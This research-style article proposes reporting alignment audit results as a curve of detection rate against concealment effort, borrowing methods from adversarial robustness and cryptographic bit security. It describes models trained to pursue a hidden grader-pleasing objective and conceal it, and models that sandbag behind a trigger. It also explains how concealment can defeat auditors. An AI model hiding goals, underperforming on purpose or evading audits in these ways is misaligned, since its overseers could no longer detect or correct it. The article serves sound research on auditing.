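# Reporting how often alignment audits detect hidden properties as a curve over the effort spent hiding them

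## What a detection rate says, and what it leaves out

An alignment audit investigates whether an AI model has undesired behaviours or goals. Developers mostly check a model by observing its behaviour and asking whether people are satisfied with it. A model can pass that check and still pursue a goal its developer never intended. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compares such a model to a corporate spy who does good work while following a private agenda.

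Real models make poor tests of an audit because nobody knows for certain what hidden properties they have. If the auditors find nothing, they may have missed something or there may have been nothing to find. Researchers therefore test audits on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a known property. The auditor is the person, team or AI agent that looks for the property. The concealer is whoever or whatever makes the property harder to find. In the experiments so far, the concealer has usually been a group of researchers, the "red team", who do not communicate with the auditors, the "blue team".

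### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

Researchers usually report audit results as a detection rate, the share of models with the hidden property that the audit correctly identifies. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean control models that the audit wrongly reports as having such a property. Judging an audit takes both rates, because an auditor who examines nothing can still get a 100% detection rate by reporting every model, or a 0% false-alarm rate by reporting none.

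A detection rate should be read together with the false-alarm rate, even when both look good. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models have a hidden goal, and an audit has a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. The audit flags 9 of the 10 models with a hidden goal and 99 of the 990 clean ones. This means 99 of its 108 flags are wrong, which a reader couldn't tell from the detection rate alone.

"Correctly identifies" is also ambiguous, because a grader can require the auditor to name the hidden goal or only to say that something is wrong with the model. The two best-documented auditing games used different criteria, and they differed in many other ways.

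### The hidden-objective game

Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, started from the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. They trained it on about 520,000 machine-written documents describing 52 invented errors in reward models, the automated graders that developers use to train chatbots. One such error was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the errors. It began exploiting the other five as well, which is good evidence that it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from the grader and not just 47 separate habits.

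Four teams who knew none of this audited the model. To pass, a team had to trace the odd behaviour to the graders' errors and list more than 90% of those errors.

- Team 1 had four people, the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and a sample of its training data. One researcher found the incriminating documents in 90 minutes.
- Team 2 had six people and the same access, and took 31 researcher-hours.
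- Team 3 had four people and the same access, but agreed not to use sparse autoencoders, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into readable features. It took 10 researcher-hours.
- Team 4 had five people from outside Anthropic, who could only exchange messages with the model. They spent more than 70 researcher-hours, identified under 15% of the behaviours and never found the objective.

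Three of the four teams succeeded, but that score depended partly on how the organisers divided the auditors. They had planned a single team with sparse autoencoders, and split it in two on the first day because one auditor in New York had solved the puzzle before most of those in California were awake. Under the original plan, the score would have been two of three. Before the game, a playtester with the same access as Teams 1 and 2 had spent nine hours on a prototype and failed. The score is also not a detection rate, which is a share of models, because all four teams examined the same model. The game included no clean model, so it has no false-alarm rate.

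Without special training, the model was "quite happy to admit" that it wanted a high score, as Anthropic put it in a summary of the work. To make the model conceal this, the red team gave it 100 steps of reinforcement learning, in which a quarter of the prompts were attempts to extract a confession. On new prompts of that kind, the share of answers that discussed the graders' errors fell from about 40% to 3%. The number of steps is a rough measure of the effort spent on concealment, because the same steps also strengthened the behaviour itself and some of the earlier training had already discouraged confession. Marks and colleagues cut this stage short for technical reasons. They acknowledge that longer training might have made the model better at concealment, but nobody audited a model trained for longer.

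### The sandbagging game

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, which could make a dangerous model look harmless. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute with the research organisation FAR.AI. A four-person red team gave five models to a five-person blue team. Two of the models, codenamed Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless their input contained a particular trigger. Cedar underperformed on most of the tests, and Oak only on a set of computer-security puzzles.

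The other three models did not sandbag, but the red team had made them look odd. Baobab overused double negatives. Maple occasionally switched languages in the middle of its reasoning. Yew was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, so it looked like a large model that performed suspiciously badly.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. It put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three benign models and at 25% for Cedar, the only model it recommended deploying. The rules rewarded confident answers, and Taylor and colleagues suspect that the team inflated its figures. Of the five models, it classified only Oak correctly. In the second phase, the team had 80 more person-hours and could also fine-tune the models (train them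 further on a few worked examples), and it classified two of the five correctly.

Fine-tuning left the detection rate unchanged. The team caught one of the two sandbaggers in each phase, Oak in the first and Cedar in the second. Oak's rating dropped from 93% to 49%, just under the 50% line that the rules set for a benign verdict. The whole improvement in the headline score came from clearing Maple, also rated 49%. The team had run out of time to fine-tune on the kind of task where Oak underperformed. When the researchers tried it afterwards, a single example raised Oak's score on those tasks by about 35 percentage points. With more time, the same team with the same tools would probably have caught both sandbaggers.

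The effort spent on hiding is reported as the amount of training. Cedar took 1,200 training steps on about 78 million tokens (word fragments), and Oak took 38 hours of training on about 79,000 samples.

In a practice round, the red team made only a "token effort". Three auditors with 40 person-hours caught one of two sandbaggers and wrongly reported none of the three benign models. The practice round and the final game don't form a curve over hiding effort, because the auditors' hours, tools and membership also changed between them. The benign models changed too; in the practice round they were ordinary unmodified models. Much of the jump in false alarms came from the red team's work on the decoys, which did nothing to hide the sandbagging in Cedar or Oak.

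### Why the two results cannot be ranked

| Audit | Hidden property found | Clean models wrongly reported | Auditors' person-hours | Recorded concealment effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | by 3 of 4 teams, in one model | no clean models | 1.5, 31, 10 and 70+ | 100 reinforcement-learning steps, partly for other purposes |
| Taylor and colleagues, practice round | in 1 of 2 models | 0 of 3 | 40 | "token effort" |
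| Same, first phase | in 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 | 160 | Cedar: 1,200 steps; Oak: 38 hours |
| Same, second phase | in 1 of 2 models | 2 of 3 | 80 more | same models |

Three in four is more than one in two. Was the first audit better? There is no way to tell from these numbers.

The two games set different tasks. In an informal commentary on the sandbagging game, Taylor and Bloom describe the search for a hidden objective as choosing among hypotheses, whereas their own auditors weighed evidence for a hypothesis fixed in advance. The auditors' access also differed. The three successful teams in the Anthropic game had training data that contained documents about the objective, and the sandbagging auditors had no such data. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* says that the methods that showed promise need more access than external evaluators often get. The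 samples are also very small. If the trials were independent, an exact 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 99% for one success in two, and from about 19% to 99% for three in four. Taylor and colleagues say that their game cannot yield quantitative detection metrics.

Even with one task, equal access and hundreds of models, the ranking would still fail because the two concealers put in different amounts of effort, and no one knows how different. Steps of reinforcement learning against confessions can't be converted into steps of Cedar's training, and neither can be converted into Oak's 38 hours. An audit that finds 75% of lightly hidden objectives might find only 10% of objectives hidden with the effort that went into Cedar, while an audit that finds 50% of well-hidden objectives might have found all of the lightly hidden ones. Each published score is one point on a curve of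 detection rate against hiding effort, but no one has plotted that curve, and the amount of effort behind each score is almost unknown.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a public copy of the grader-pleasing model. Researchers can now compare different audits fairly on the same model, but only at one level of concealment. In 2026 Anthropic ran a blind auditing game on three models that it had trained to commit sabotage but not to hide it, which puts them near zero on the effort axis. *AuditBench* (2026) systematically varies how well its models resist direct questioning.

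### The detection curve

The missing curve needs an exact definition. Hold the audit fixed: the same auditors, access and hours. Hold the hidden property and the starting model fixed as well. Let b be the concealment budget, the most effort, in a stated unit, that the concealer may spend on hiding the property. For each possible way of hiding it, call it c, let p(c) be the probability that this audit identifies the property in a model hidden in that way. The detection curve is then

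D(b) = the minimum of p(c) over every c that costs at most b and leaves the property present.

In words, D(b) is the lowest detection rate that any concealment costing at most b can produce while the property remains present. (A mathematician would write "infimum" for "minimum", in case the lowest value is approached and never reached.)

The minimum is needed because a red team can spend its effort on the wrong kind of concealment. In the Anthropic game, secrecy training kept the model from confessing, but three teams then found the hidden property through the training data. Their success shows that this particular concealment could be detected, but it is weak evidence of what the same effort could have achieved if the red team had aimed it at the data. An average over concealments would have the same weakness, since it would depend on which ones the testers happened to think of.

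The condition about the property excludes cases where the hidden goal has been removed. Removing the goal is the surest way to stop an audit from finding it, but the audit is then right to find nothing. Both games included a check that the property was present. Taylor and colleagues required a sandbagging model to score at least 10 percentage points better on some test with its trigger than without, by a statistically significant margin. Marks and colleagues checked that their model exploited errors it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

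The true curve can never rise as effort increases, because each point covers every concealment that takes "at most" that much effort. Any concealment that takes at most 100 units also takes at most 1,000, so a concealer with 1,000 units has all the options available with 100, plus some others. The lowest detection rate among the larger set of options therefore cannot be higher than the lowest among the smaller set.

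Measured detection rates can still rise with effort. Suppose testers try one concealment at each of three levels of effort, and the audit detects 80% of models at 10 units, 40% at 100 and 60% at 1,000. Extra effort could easily backfire like this. Marks and colleagues found that longer training made their model's answers increasingly incoherent, and incoherence invites suspicion. The 60% is accurate for the third concealment, but it is not an estimate of D(1,000), which is at most 40% because the 100-unit concealment is still available.

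For the same reason, any measured curve is an upper bound on the true curve, apart from sampling error. D(b) is the lowest detection rate over all concealments possible at budget b, including those nobody has thought of. Testers can try only a handful at each budget, and the lowest rate among those is at least as high as the lowest among all. Rules that restrict the concealer widen the possible gap between the two curves. In the sandbagging game, the red team could not train its models against detectors that read a model's internals, so a concealer without that restriction might have done better on the same budget.

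A low detection rate is therefore stronger evidence than a high one. If it was measured on enough models, it shows that the audit is unreliable at that hiding budget and at any larger one, because someone has already found a way past it. A high rate shows only that the concealment methods tried so far have failed, so its value depends on how hard and how cleverly the testers tried to hide the properties.

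D(b) also doesn't measure false alarms. An auditor who flags every model as having a hidden property would have a detection rate of 100% at any budget, so the false-alarm rate has to appear alongside the curve.

Audit results could be reported as D(b) instead of as one score, much as people who test image classifiers against tampered inputs have long plotted accuracy against the size of the attack. The main objection is the amount of work. A curve requires models with properties hidden at several levels of effort, and a new blind audit at each level. The sandbagging game took 240 person-hours of auditing for a single level, had too few models to estimate a rate, and used a team that could not repeat the exercise once it knew the answers. Taylor and colleagues suggest that automated auditing agents may be a way to get quantitative results from such games. Whether the curve is worth the extra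 work depends on how often it would change a decision based on the single score.

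## Deciding whether one score is enough: the experience of adversarial robustness testing

People who test image classifiers have had to choose between reporting a single score and a curve for years. Their results give some idea of how often a curve would change a decision.

### The robustness-perturbation curve

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model give a wrong answer. In the standard case, an attacker changes the pixels of a photo too slightly for a person to notice, and a classifier that had recognised the photo then misclassifies it. Testers set a maximum size for the change, written ε (epsilon).

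Mathematicians have several ways to measure that size, called norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, so with ε = 8/255 the attacker can move every value by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, treated as lists of numbers. The ℓ1 norm is the total size of all the changes, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of pixels changed.

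A classifier's robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs it still classifies correctly when an attacker may make any change of size up to ε. In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proposed treating robustness as a function of ε instead of measuring it at a single value. The graph of robust accuracy against ε is called the robustness-perturbation curve.

The whole curve follows from one number per input, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues set out in *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026). Let d be the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong about a given input, with d = 0 if it was wrong already. For n inputs,

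ρ(ε) = (number of inputs with d > ε) / n.

If the smallest successful changes to five images are 0, 1, 2, 4 and 9, in units of 1/255, the classifier gets 80% of the images right at ε = 0, 60% at 1, 40% at 2, 20% at 4, and none from 9 onwards.

Real attacks find a change that fools the classifier, but not always the smallest one. The measured d is then too large, so a classifier can look robust because the attack was weak. The measured curve therefore lies on or above the true one, as a measured detection curve does.

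### How hard the attacker searched

By 2019, later attacks had quickly broken most published defences. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, wrote a checklist for catching weak attacks before publication. Three of the checks concern curves:

- The attack's success rate must rise with ε, because an attacker who may make large changes can still make small ones. If the rate ever falls, the attack is probably at fault.
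- The ε axis must extend until the attack succeeds on every input. With no limit, an attacker can simply replace the image with a picture of something else, so an unlimited attack that fails contains a mistake.
- Doubling the number of iterations, the small steps by which an attack improves its change, should make no difference. If it raises the success rate, the attack had not finished searching.

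The last check calls for running an attack with as much search effort as it can use. Carlini and colleagues argue that few realistic attackers could compute 100 iterations but not 1,000. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) tests 16 defences against 15 attacks and plots accuracy both against ε, with search effort fixed, and against the number of iterations or queries, with ε fixed. If one defence's accuracy falls to zero after 10 iterations and another's after 100, their worst-case accuracy is the same, but the second plot shows that the second defence takes more work to break.

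A short search can make a model look much more robust than it is. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, held ε fixed and attacked 42 pretrained image models with 10 steps and then with 200. One model, ViT-B/16, kept 60.1% of its correct answers after 10 steps and 8.4% after 200. Another, DINO ViT-S/16, lost only 2 percentage points. Across all 42 models, the ten-step score did not predict which ones would collapse (rank correlation -0.006). The longer attack took about 19 times as much computation.

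Comparing the ten-step attack with a single-step one predicted which models would later collapse better than the ten-step score did. Huang and colleagues measured the classifier's lead for the correct category over the runner-up, and how much more of that lead ten steps removed than one step did. This extra loss, suitably scaled, had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the later collapse. Seventeen models lost at least 20 points under the longer attack. The 11 models with the largest extra loss were all among those 17, but only five of the 11 picked by ten-step score were, about as many as chance would give.

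Nobody has tried an equivalent for audits, but auditors could record how confident they were in each verdict. If their confidence fell sharply at a small concealment budget, that might be a sign that a larger budget would defeat the audit, even if the detection rate was still 100%.

### How much the ranking depends on ε

Robustness papers have often reported one point all the same. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, looked at 22 papers from three leading conferences and found that 12 gave results for only one ε. They then compared classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten categories. These are the robust accuracies of four classifiers whose developers had trained them to resist attack:

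| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (on attacked images) | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Adversarial training plus wider margins | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Robust loss function | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Wider margins under several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at ε = 1/255 and last at ε = 8/255, and all three values are within the range that papers normally use. Risse and colleagues also proved that testing at a few values of ε can't rule out such reversals. For any two finite lists of ε values with no value in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every ε on one list and the other is more robust at every ε on the other. In the proof, each classifier has its own group of nearby data points, with their distances staggered so the two error rates keep overtaking each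 other as ε grows. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common.

Some curves also bent near the ε used in training, which may mean that the training had pushed images only just past that threshold. An audit tuned on models at one level of concealment could have the same weakness.

Some crossings between curves don't matter. Dong and colleagues found that a training method called TRADES beat ordinary adversarial training at ε = 0.05 and lost to it at 0.15. The developers had trained both classifiers for changes of up to 8/255, or about 0.03, so the curves cross well outside the range the classifiers were meant for.

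Scionis and colleagues measured rank changes on a larger scale, using 20 defences for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, a larger photo dataset. They tested each defence on 1,000 images under each norm and ranked the defences at ten values of ε with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The public leaderboard RobustBench also uses AutoAttack, but at only one ε per norm. Under the ℓ2 norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places somewhere in the range of ε. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two.

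These counts probably overstate how often the curve would change a decision. They cover small values of ε, where the ranking mostly reflects accuracy on unaltered images, and large values, where many defences have little accuracy left. The paper shows only two pairs that swap order beyond the usual ε, and one of them is the only such pair under ℓ∞.

A buyer who wants the most robust defence could pick the one with the highest robust accuracy at the usual ε. Scionis and colleagues also score each defence on its whole curve, and the same defence comes first on both measures in four of the six combinations of dataset and norm that have both figures. The winner changes in the two ℓ∞ cases, where the leader at the usual ε was ahead of the runner-up by one image in 1,000. A single point was therefore enough to identify a clear winner, but not to rank the other defences.

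### Attack frontiers and area indices

Scoring a whole curve requires a good estimate of it. Different attacks succeed on different images, so for each image Scionis and colleagues take the smallest successful change found by any attack in their pool. The curve built from these values is the attack frontier, the lowest the pool can produce.

The frontier also gives a way to grade an attack. The area under a robustness-perturbation curve equals the average of d over all inputs. In the five-image example, it is (0 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 9) / 5 = 3.2. A strong attack finds small changes and leaves a small area. The attack optimality index is

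(A₀ − A) / (A₀ − A*),

where A is the area that the attack leaves, A* is the area under the frontier, and A₀ is the area if accuracy never fell at all before the ε at which the frontier reaches zero. An attack that matches the frontier everywhere scores 1. The idea comes from *AttackBench* (2024), which also held every attack to the same maximum number of queries so that none could win by running longer.

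Attacks score very differently on this scale, even when they share a name. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 102 attacks. On CIFAR-10, one library's version of an attack called APGD scored 90.9% and another library's version scored 26%. A defence tested only with the weaker version would look much more robust than it is. Nobody can grade an audit's red team this way, because there is no pool of concealers to compare it with.

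Scionis and colleagues built bundles of attacks with total budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. They chose the bundles using 17 of the defences and tested them on the other 13, where the largest bundle scored about 99% or better on average under each of the three norms that AutoAttack covers. That is close to the best result of this pool, but the pool contains only attacks with access to the model's internals, and other attacks might do better.

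More queries can only lower a measured curve, so testers can sometimes reject a new defence without testing it fully. If its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000, further attacks on the new defence can only widen the gap, though better attacks on the established one could still narrow it. The same reasoning would apply to audits. If a hasty concealer defeats a new audit more often than a thorough concealer defeats the existing one on the same budgets, the new audit doesn't need a full curve.

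Scionis and colleagues rank defences without choosing an ε. They build a defence frontier by taking, for each image, the largest d (the size of the smallest successful change) that any of the defences achieves. Their defense optimality index is the area under a defence's curve divided by the area under this frontier. Since the area is an average, the index ranks defences by their average d. Adding a better defence to the pool lowers the other defences' indices but doesn't change their order.

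The average does not show where on the curve a defence is strong. Two CIFAR-10 defences, labelled C9 and C19, have almost the same index under ℓ2, at 60.4% and 59.5%. At the usual ε of 0.5, C19 gets 70.3% of images right and C9 only 58.9%, but C9 does better at larger ε. C19 is therefore the better choice against attacks of about 0.5, despite its lower index. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this limit and advise users to consider which part of the curve matters to them.

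The index still depends on the choice of norm. The defence labelled C6 ranks first of 20 under ℓ∞ and 16th under ℓ2. This suggests that a summary of an audit's whole detection curve would still depend on the unit used to measure concealment effort.

### From classifiers to audits

Most parts of a robustness test have a counterpart in an audit:

| Robustness test | Alignment audit |
|---|---|
| Classifier | Audit, with fixed auditors, access and hours |
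| Attacker | Concealer |
| Original image | Model organism before any hiding |
| Altered image | The same model organism after hiding |
| Maximum change, ε | Concealment budget, b |
| Smallest successful change, d | Smallest budget at which the model organism escapes detection |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | Detection rate at zero budget |

If the audit always gives the same verdict on the same model, each model organism has a smallest budget at which it escapes detection, its escaping budget. The detection rate at budget b is then the share of model organisms whose escaping budget is greater than b. Suppose four of five model organisms escape at 5, 20, 20 and 300 hours of concealment work, and the fifth is still caught at 1,000 hours, the most anyone tried. The detection rate is 100% at zero hours, then falls to 80% at 5, 40% at 20 and 20% at 300, where it stays up to 1,000.

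An area index would not work here because one model organism never escaped detection, so the average budget needed to escape is unknown. The median is 20 hours, however large a budget that organism would have needed. For attacks with no limit on how much they change the input, Carlini and colleagues recommend the mean or median change as the best single number, but the median looks safer for audits.

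Averages would also depend on whether the effort axis is linear or logarithmic, because concealment budgets may range from a few hours to thousands. Suppose audit A stops detecting the hidden property in one test model at 10 hours of concealment effort and in another at 1,000, while audit B stops detecting it in both at 200. On a linear axis, the average is 505 hours for A and 200 for B. On a logarithmic axis, which gives equal space to each tenfold increase, A's average is 100 hours and B's is still 200, so B ranks higher.

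Existing test models don't yet fit this scheme well. *AuditBench* has 56 models but only 14 hidden behaviours. Models with the same behaviour are more like altered versions of one image than like separate images, so a curve from this set would rest on 14 inputs, not 56. *AuditBench* found that models with better adversarial training against confession were harder to audit. But the method of implanting the behaviours also varied, and models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations. A curve would need models that share one implanting method and have increasing amounts of secrecy training.

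Testers should also take the worst case separately for each model organism. If there are two organisms and two hiding methods, each of which works on a different organism, then either method alone leaves a detection rate of 50%. But a concealer who picks the right method for each organism reduces the rate to zero.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A classifier normally gives the same answer every time it receives the same image, so one successful attack is enough to show that it can be fooled. Repeated audits of the same model can give different results. Suppose an audit has an 80% chance of detecting a hidden property regardless of how it was concealed, and testers try five concealment methods with one audit each. About two times in three, the audit will miss at least one of them. A tester who kept only the worst result would then attribute a chance miss to the concealment method. Finding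 the worst case therefore takes repeated audits of each model, by auditors who haven't seen it before.

The rule that the axis must extend until attacks always succeed doesn't carry over either. An attacker with no limit can always succeed by replacing the picture. The equivalent for a concealer is to remove the hidden property, which the definition of the detection curve forbids. Perhaps no concealment that leaves the property in place can defeat the audit. The curve would then level off above the false-alarm rate, but it would also do so if the concealers had run out of ideas.

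Image tests can also go wrong because they assume that a small change to an image never changes the right answer, and so count a classifier's unchanging answers as robust. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examined a classifier of handwritten digits with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, no change up to ε = 0.4 could alter its correct answer. The researchers altered digits within that limit so that people read them as different digits. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by an automated attack and on 12% of those the researchers altered by hand.

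An audit could earn false credit in the same way. Auditors who find training documents about a hidden goal might report the goal even if later training had removed it. Testers have to check at every budget that the model still has the property.

The most important difference is that ε limits the size of a change, while a concealment budget usually limits work. An attacker on an image may search as long as needed for the best change within ε, so doubling the iterations should make no difference. In an audit test, doubling the concealer's training moves the result along the horizontal axis, and detection may well fall. The closest image experiments fix ε and vary the search, such as the comparison of 10 and 200 steps by Huang and colleagues. Testers can still adapt the doubling check by keeping the budget fixed and trying twice as many ways of using it. If the lowest detection rate drops by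 more than chance would explain, they had not yet found the worst case.

A limit on change also keeps its meaning over time. An ε of 8/255 is the same in 2026 as it was in 2019, whoever the attacker is, but a curve over hours of work will go out of date, because 100 hours achieve more as methods and computers improve.

The data also give some idea of what counts as a large change. Risse and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance between images of different categories and found that the closest pair was 0.88 apart for handwritten digits and 0.07 apart for traffic signs. Demanding robustness at 0.3 is therefore reasonable for digits but impossible to meet for signs. Nothing in a hidden property shows how much concealment effort counts as large, because that depends on the resources a real concealer might have.

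Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give reasons to doubt that it would help to limit the size of the change to the model instead. They argue that attacks on language models have no meaningful counterpart to ε, the limit on how much an attack may change an image. That limit made sense because a small change to an image leaves the right answer unchanged. A language model should never give harmful instructions, whatever the input, so there is no reason to keep the input close to an original. Attackers may now also alter the model itself, which would make an attack on an image classifier trivial. A concealer who trains the model can alter it from the start, and a small change to its weights is not necessarily harder to detect than a large one.

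For scientific purposes, Rando and colleagues still recommend measurement on narrow, well-defined problems of the kind that ε once provided. Measuring a detection curve for one stated kind of concealment work would be such a problem, although it would reveal little about a concealer who worked in some other way. Cryptographers have long worked with limits on work, which they express in bits of security.

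## Deciding whether one number can summarise the curve: the experience of cryptography

### Bits of security

Cryptographers rate a scheme by the work it takes to break it. Skórski (2015), in *A Time-Success Ratio Analysis of wPRF-based Leakage-Resilient Stream Ciphers*, gives a definition that goes back to the cryptographer Michael Luby. A scheme has k bits of security if every attacker who runs for time t breaks it with probability below t × 2⁻ᵏ. Suppose the best attack on a scheme takes 2⁶⁰ steps and succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. Dividing the steps by the probability gives 2⁸⁰, so the scheme has 80 bits of security.

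The rating applies however much computation an attacker can do. Against an 80-bit scheme, an attacker with 2⁵⁰ steps has at most about one chance in a billion, and one with 2⁷⁰ steps has at most about one in a thousand. A single number can summarise this whole curve because cryptographers assume that the chance of success grows in proportion to effort. This is exactly true of guessing keys, since trying twice as many keys doubles the chance of success. For other attacks, *Bit Security* (Micciancio and Schultz-Wu, 2024) explains that the assumption rests on repetition. Suppose an attack takes 2⁶⁰ steps and has a one-in-a-million chance of success. An attacker who can check whether each attempt has worked can run it about a million times, which takes about 2⁸⁰ steps in total and raises the chance of success to about 63%.

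A single number makes unlike results comparable. Skórski looked at security proofs for a group of ciphers that tolerate leaks of their internal state. The proofs covered attackers with different mixes of running time and success probability, so nobody could say which proof was best. He converted the results to bits of security and found that every proof guaranteed less than a quarter of the security of the cipher's main component.

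Even here, a single number leaves out part of the curve. Two schemes can both have 80 bits of security even though a 2⁶⁰-step attack breaks one of them once in a million tries and no attack of fewer than 2⁸⁰ steps breaks the other. Cryptographers sometimes use a pair of numbers for this reason. Micciancio and Schultz-Wu study a definition that allows a protocol to have both a quick attack that almost never works, for example with an advantage below 2⁻⁸⁰, and a reliable attack that takes more than 2¹²⁸ steps.

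Nobody knows of such a law for audits. A concealer's chance of escaping detection might stay near zero up to some budget and then jump, or it might rise for a while and level off. The repetition argument doesn't help either, because a concealer who makes ten versions of a model usually can't tell which of them would pass the audit, whereas a codebreaker can tell when a key works. Ten attempts of 10 hours each may be worth much less than one attempt of 100 hours, or much more. If an audit misses 5% of models after 10 hours of concealment, testers can't calculate what it would miss after 100. Experiments may one day show that detection falls by a fixed fraction with every tenfold increase in effort, in which case one number would do, but testers would have to measure many curves to establish that.

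### Telling two cases apart

Some attackers only have to tell two cases apart, such as an encrypted message and random noise, rather than find a key. Guessing at random is right half the time, so the obvious fix is to count only the advantage over guessing, δ = 2p − 1, where p is the probability of a right answer. The security would then be log₂(t/δ) bits.

Micciancio and Walter (2018), in *On the bit security of cryptographic primitives*, explain why this formula fails. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret into a long string that looks random. For any generator with a 128-bit secret, there are very quick attacks with an advantage of about 2⁻⁶⁴. The formula therefore gives it at most about 64 bits, even if recovering the secret takes the full 2¹²⁸ steps. Micciancio and Walter let the attacker answer "don't know". If the attacker gives an answer with probability α, and has advantage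 δ when it does, the security is

log₂(t / (αδ²)).

If δ is squared, the same quick attack is compatible with 128 bits of security. Squaring δ is also consistent with ordinary statistics, because it takes about 1/δ² tosses to tell a coin with a small bias δ from a fair one.

Some audits, such as naming a hidden objective, resemble finding a key, while others, such as judging whether a model is sandbagging, only tell two cases apart. Suppose half the models in a test have a hidden property. Auditor A gives a verdict on 1% of them, is always right, and answers "don't know" for the rest. Auditor B gives a verdict on every model and is right 50.5% of the time. If A had to guess whenever it didn't know, it would also be right 50.5% of the time. Yet αδ² is 0.01 for A and 0.0001 for B, so B would need about 100 times as many trials to provide the same evidence. Testers lose this difference if they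 make every auditor answer yes or no. The sandbagging game kept it by asking for a probability on each model.

### Comparison with a reference attack

The number of steps in an attack depends on what counts as a step. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to avoid this problem in 2016, when it asked for encryption schemes that could withstand quantum computers. It defined five security categories, each by a reference attack. A scheme belongs in category 1 if breaking it takes at least as many resources as searching for the key of AES-128, a standard cipher with 128-bit keys. The reference for category 3 is AES-192. The comparison had to hold under every measure of resources that NIST considered relevant in practice. NIST said the categories were mainly meant to help it compare submissions at specific benchmark levels, and that it might refine the benchmarks as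 theory advanced.

People who test audits could borrow the idea by choosing a simple reference audit, such as an interview with the model, and reporting whether another audit takes more effort to defeat. That would at least give readers a familiar point of comparison, though nobody has agreed on a reference audit.

A published security level can only fall as researchers find better attacks, provided they keep the same cost model (the rule for turning an attack's resources into one number). The level is the lowest such number among known attacks, so a new attack either lowers it or leaves it unchanged. Gupta and Rana (2026) state as a formal result in *GAUGE* that the known level is an upper bound on the true one. A measured detection curve is an upper bound on the true curve for the same reason.

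The effort needed to break a scheme can fall suddenly. Gupta and Rana list 22 mathematical assumptions behind cryptographic schemes. Researchers have broken ten of them, 6 to 22 years after they were introduced. One of the ten had stood for 11 years when an attack broke a scheme based on it in about an hour on a laptop. Progress against lattice problems, which many newer schemes rely on, has also been uneven. Between 2008 and 2016, better algorithms reduced the computation needed to solve one reference problem by 78 bits, or a factor of 2^78, but there was no further reduction over the next nine years.

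Published security levels sometimes rise, but only when someone corrects an error or changes the method of counting. Kyber's designers raised the rating of the smallest version of their lattice scheme from 112 to 118 bits by redefining the measure.

### The dispute over Kyber-512

Two computers can use Kyber to agree on a secret key. NIST selected it in 2022 and published it as a standard in August 2024 under the name ML-KEM. The smallest version, Kyber-512 (now ML-KEM-512), was meant for category 1. In April 2022, the Israeli organisation MATZOV published an attack that it estimated would take 2¹³⁷ bit operations, while searching for an AES-128 key takes about 2¹⁴³. By that count, Kyber-512 misses its category by 6 bits, a factor of 64.

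The count leaves out the work of accessing memory, and MATZOV's attack needs an enormous amount of memory. Moody (2022), in *Parameter selection for the selected algorithms*, announced on behalf of NIST that the agency planned to keep Kyber-512. He accepted that the scheme might be "a few bits below" AES-128 when memory access is not counted, but thought it unlikely to fall short under any realistic way of counting it.

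A week later his colleague Ray Perlner gave the arithmetic in the same thread. Estimates by the designers of two rival schemes, NTRU and NTRU Prime, suggested that memory access adds roughly 20 to 40 bits. Kyber-512 needed only 6 to get from 137 to 143. Perlner argued that it would probably be safe even if unresolved questions about the attack took away another 16 bits. About 5 bits can be added back, because MATZOV had gained them by speeding up local computation, which wouldn't help an attacker held up by memory. That gives 137 − 16 + 5 = 126, which is 17 bits short of 143, and the lower estimate of 20 covers the gap.

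Bernstein (2023), a cryptographer who helped design NTRU Prime, disputed the sum because it multiplies two amounts of work that should be added. Suppose an attack has 2⁹⁵ rounds, and each round involves 2²⁵ bit operations plus memory access equivalent to 2³⁵ bit operations. One round takes the equivalent of 2²⁵ + 2³⁵ bit operations, which is barely more than 2³⁵, so the whole attack takes about 2¹³⁰. If someone instead starts from the attack's 2¹²⁰ bit operations (2⁹⁵ × 2²⁵) and adds 35 to the exponent for memory, they get 2¹⁵⁵. The AES-128 threshold of 2¹⁴³ lies between the two results.

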